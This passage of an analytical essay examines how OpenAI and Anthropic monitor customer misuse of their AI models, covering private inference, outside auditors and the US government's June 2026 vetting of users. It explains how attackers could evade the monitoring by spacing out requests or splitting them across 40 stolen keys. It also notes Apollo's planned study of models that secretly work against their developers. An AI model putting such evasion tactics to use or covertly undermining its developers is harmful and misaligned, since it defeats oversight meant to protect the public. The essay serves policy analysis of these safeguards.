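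OpenAI began testing a product of this kind, Private Inference, with a few customers on 25 November. It protects requests and answers while the model is processing them. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*, notes that such a system is only as good as its attestation. Customers also have to trust the company that made the chip.

In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Tetali argues that these methods could give safety checks stronger guarantees than a written policy can, but lists software updates, appeals and incidents among the unsolved problems. Updates are difficult because every new version of the program has a new fingerprint, so somebody has to inspect it before customers can sensibly accept it. If attackers find a way past the check, the provider will want to install a repair within a day, but a thorough inspection might take weeks.

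There is less evidence on whether the two systems catch much misuse. Anthropic published the number of attacks that got past its weapons classifiers, but neither company gave detection or false-alarm rates when it announced its new system. Neither disclosed what counts as an attack. Anthropic also has not said how long its rolling window is, and Help Net Security points out that an attacker could hide by spacing out requests.

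### When the customer is the wrongdoer

Leaving the records with the customer works well when the customer is the victim. If a thief uses a bank's key, the bank wants to stop the thief and knows which of its staff were working that night. The security firm can also clear up a false alarm quickly because it, unlike OpenAI, has its clients' written permissions.

Leaving the records and alerts with the customer works badly if the customer is the one misusing the system. If the French agency with 70 invented news sites had used Anthropic's system, any alert about the sites would have gone to the agency. A dishonest customer can ignore an alert, study what triggered it or delete the records. In a security firm with three employees, a tester who is attacking strangers may also be the person who reads the alerts.

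Both companies can answer that they offer these systems only to customers they consider eligible, mostly established businesses with a reputation to lose. That excludes many criminals, but the check on dishonest customers again depends on vetting. OpenAI's design is safer here because OpenAI learns of the alert whatever the customer does.

But OpenAI can't tell a true alarm from a false one if it knows only the category and severity. In the earlier example, about half the alarms were false even after a strong second check, so if OpenAI suspended every customer with an alert, about half the suspensions would be mistakes. If it waited for each customer to explain, a guilty one would gain several days. OpenAI could instead restore normal refusals at once and suspend the account only if the customer gave no good explanation. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* observed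 in August that OpenAI had given few details about how it would handle false alarms.

To clear itself of suspicion, even an honest security firm may have to show OpenAI the requests it wanted to keep secret, including any that reveal its clients' unfixed vulnerabilities.

The provider also needs to know that the records it eventually sees are genuine. It could check them using the digital fingerprints described earlier, without keeping any text.

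Scattered records make some attacks harder to see. Suppose a thief sends 200 harmful requests, the software has a 10% chance of flagging each one, and three flags on one account trigger an alert. If all 200 go through one key, an alert is almost certain. If the thief spreads them over 40 stolen keys from different accounts, five to each, the chance of any alert is only about 29%. A provider that held all the text could notice that the 40 accounts were attacking the same victim. One that saw only the weak signals, such as single flags, from all its customers could still notice that many had arrived in the same week. Both companies say they want to catch misuse coordinated across accounts, but neither says in its announcement whether the software compares different customers' records.

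### An outside auditor

An auditor could hold the records instead, so that neither the provider nor a dishonest customer controlled them. But this creates another copy that thieves could steal, and METR's lost key shows that respected outsiders have security failures too. An auditor is more useful for examining the system and settling disputes. If the security firm appealed a suspension, the auditor could read the disputed requests under a confidentiality agreement and tell OpenAI only whether the alert was correct. The firm could then defend itself without revealing its clients' secrets to OpenAI.

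The auditor would first confirm that the program running on customers' data matches the version the provider has shown. The auditor could then try to extract text as a rogue employee might and, with a customer's permission, stage some misuse to see whether an alert reaches someone who would act on it. A customer can check its own access logs for signs of snooping, but it can't easily find out how much misuse the software misses.

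By early September 2026 neither company had published an independent audit of its design. Outsiders have since gained more access to OpenAI in general. In November the company announced "embedded assessments", in which outside organisations work on its premises, starting with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that assessors can see source code, monitoring systems and unreleased models where their work requires it. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication.

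That is probably enough access to examine Private Safety Processing, but the four organisations will be checking how OpenAI monitors its models. Apollo will study whether models secretly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect this. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which is training based on rewards. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training. Customers still need somebody to check how OpenAI monitors them.

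Government institutes could do some of this. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* says that testing by the American and British institutes improved the company's security. Officials looked for faults in the safeguards and left Anthropic to choose its customers. In June 2026 the American government took on a much larger role.

### How Washington approved users in June 2026

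Early that month President Trump signed an executive order setting up a framework for the government to examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The order called developers' participation voluntary, and officials were still working out the details.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. A few days later it took both offline to comply with a separate directive from Trump that barred foreign nationals from using them. Americans lost access too, presumably because Anthropic could not reliably tell users' nationality.

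On 26 June OpenAI announced that, at the administration's request, it was temporarily limiting GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the administration had approved. OpenAI did not name the roughly 20 customers. Two months earlier, OpenAI had been expanding its own programme for security work to thousands of individuals.

A few hours later Anthropic said the government would let it give Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, stayed offline. A possible justification for allowing only the version with fewer safeguards is that officials could check a few Mythos users, whereas Fable was for the general public.

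OpenAI complied but said this kind of approval should not become "the long-term default". It described the restriction as a temporary step before wider release in the following weeks. The company also said that Sol was better at finding and fixing weaknesses than at carrying out attacks, and did not cross OpenAI's own risk threshold. It admitted that Sol might pose unforeseen risks, especially if users combined it with other tools. That possibility supports a gradual release, but it is no particular reason for officials to pick the customers.

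A broad group of security experts criticised the action against Fable. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, said that almost nobody in his industry thought the action had a factual basis. According to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*, he had read Amazon's analysis of research on Fable and found no risks that other public models, including Chinese ones, didn't share. Amazon is Anthropic's main cloud backer, so its analysis was not independent, and Stamos works for an AI security company. Still, his claim was specific enough that the government could have answered it with evidence.

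The White House said only that it was continuing to work with developers on the challenges of a fast-growing technology. David Sacks, who co-leads Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, blamed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for alarming officials in April. Sacks said Amodei had described Mythos as a cyber weapon, but conceded there was "some truth" in the warning.

These restrictions had ended by November. Fable was on general release, and users with standard access could use GPT-5.6 Sol with its standard safeguards. Both companies again decide who gets fuller access to their newer models. It is less clear whether the government ever completed its framework for examining models, or what would prevent another directive like June's. OpenAI has agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary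 agreement from September, but outside assessment of a company is different from government approval of its users.

### Whether officials should approve users

The best reason for state vetting is that governments know things companies don't. An intelligence agency may know that a respectable-looking security firm is a front for a foreign state, but be unable to tell OpenAI how it knows. A government could also make one decision that bound every provider, so a user rejected by one could not simply apply to another. Precedents include the FBI's checks on people who work with dangerous pathogens and the interagency review of data centres that would receive advanced chips.

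Supporters can add that people who answer to the public should decide who may use such powerful tools. OpenAI's support staff can't explain to an applicant why a verification check failed. A public agency could follow published criteria and give reasons for its decisions, and a court could overrule it.

In June, officials offered few of these protections. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that the administration was choosing company by company, with "No law. No process. No oversight." (AsiaOne, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, 2026). Trahan is a political opponent of the administration and co-wrote a bill to regulate AI, but outsiders couldn't check whether officials had chosen the approved customers fairly because the customers weren't named.

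The government's dispute with Anthropic increased suspicion of favouritism. The Pentagon had designated the company a national security risk after it raised ethical concerns about AI in war, and Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Claude. Anthropic was suing over this. This doesn't prove that the June directive was retaliation, but a government fighting a company in court will have trouble persuading people that it is judging the company's models impartially.

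Delay also harms defenders, because a 30-day examination would use up about a sixth of their roughly six-month lead over attackers with open models. The delay may be worthwhile when officials find something serious. Secret evidence could have justified the action against Fable, but nobody outside the government can assess evidence they haven't seen. Officials later lifted the restrictions, which left it unclear whether the danger had passed or had never existed.

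Governments could contribute what they know without approving every customer. An agency could warn a provider about a particular applicant. A law could also require providers to refuse people on a defined list, while giving those people notice where possible and letting them appeal to a judge who can see the secret evidence. The provider would decide the remaining cases. The FBI does something similar when it checks people who would work with dangerous pathogens. It looks for specific legal bars and leaves each laboratory to choose its staff.

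Letting the state hold the requests themselves would be much more dangerous. A government that could search them would learn what lawyers, journalists and political opponents ask AI systems, and a later government could use the same archive for a different purpose. Police access to other kinds of records gives some reason for worry. The Next Web mentions that Flock Safety, a surveillance company, cut its storage period to seven days in August 2026 after dozens of cases of abuse by police. An agency investigating a particular crime can ask a court for one customer's records wherever they are held.
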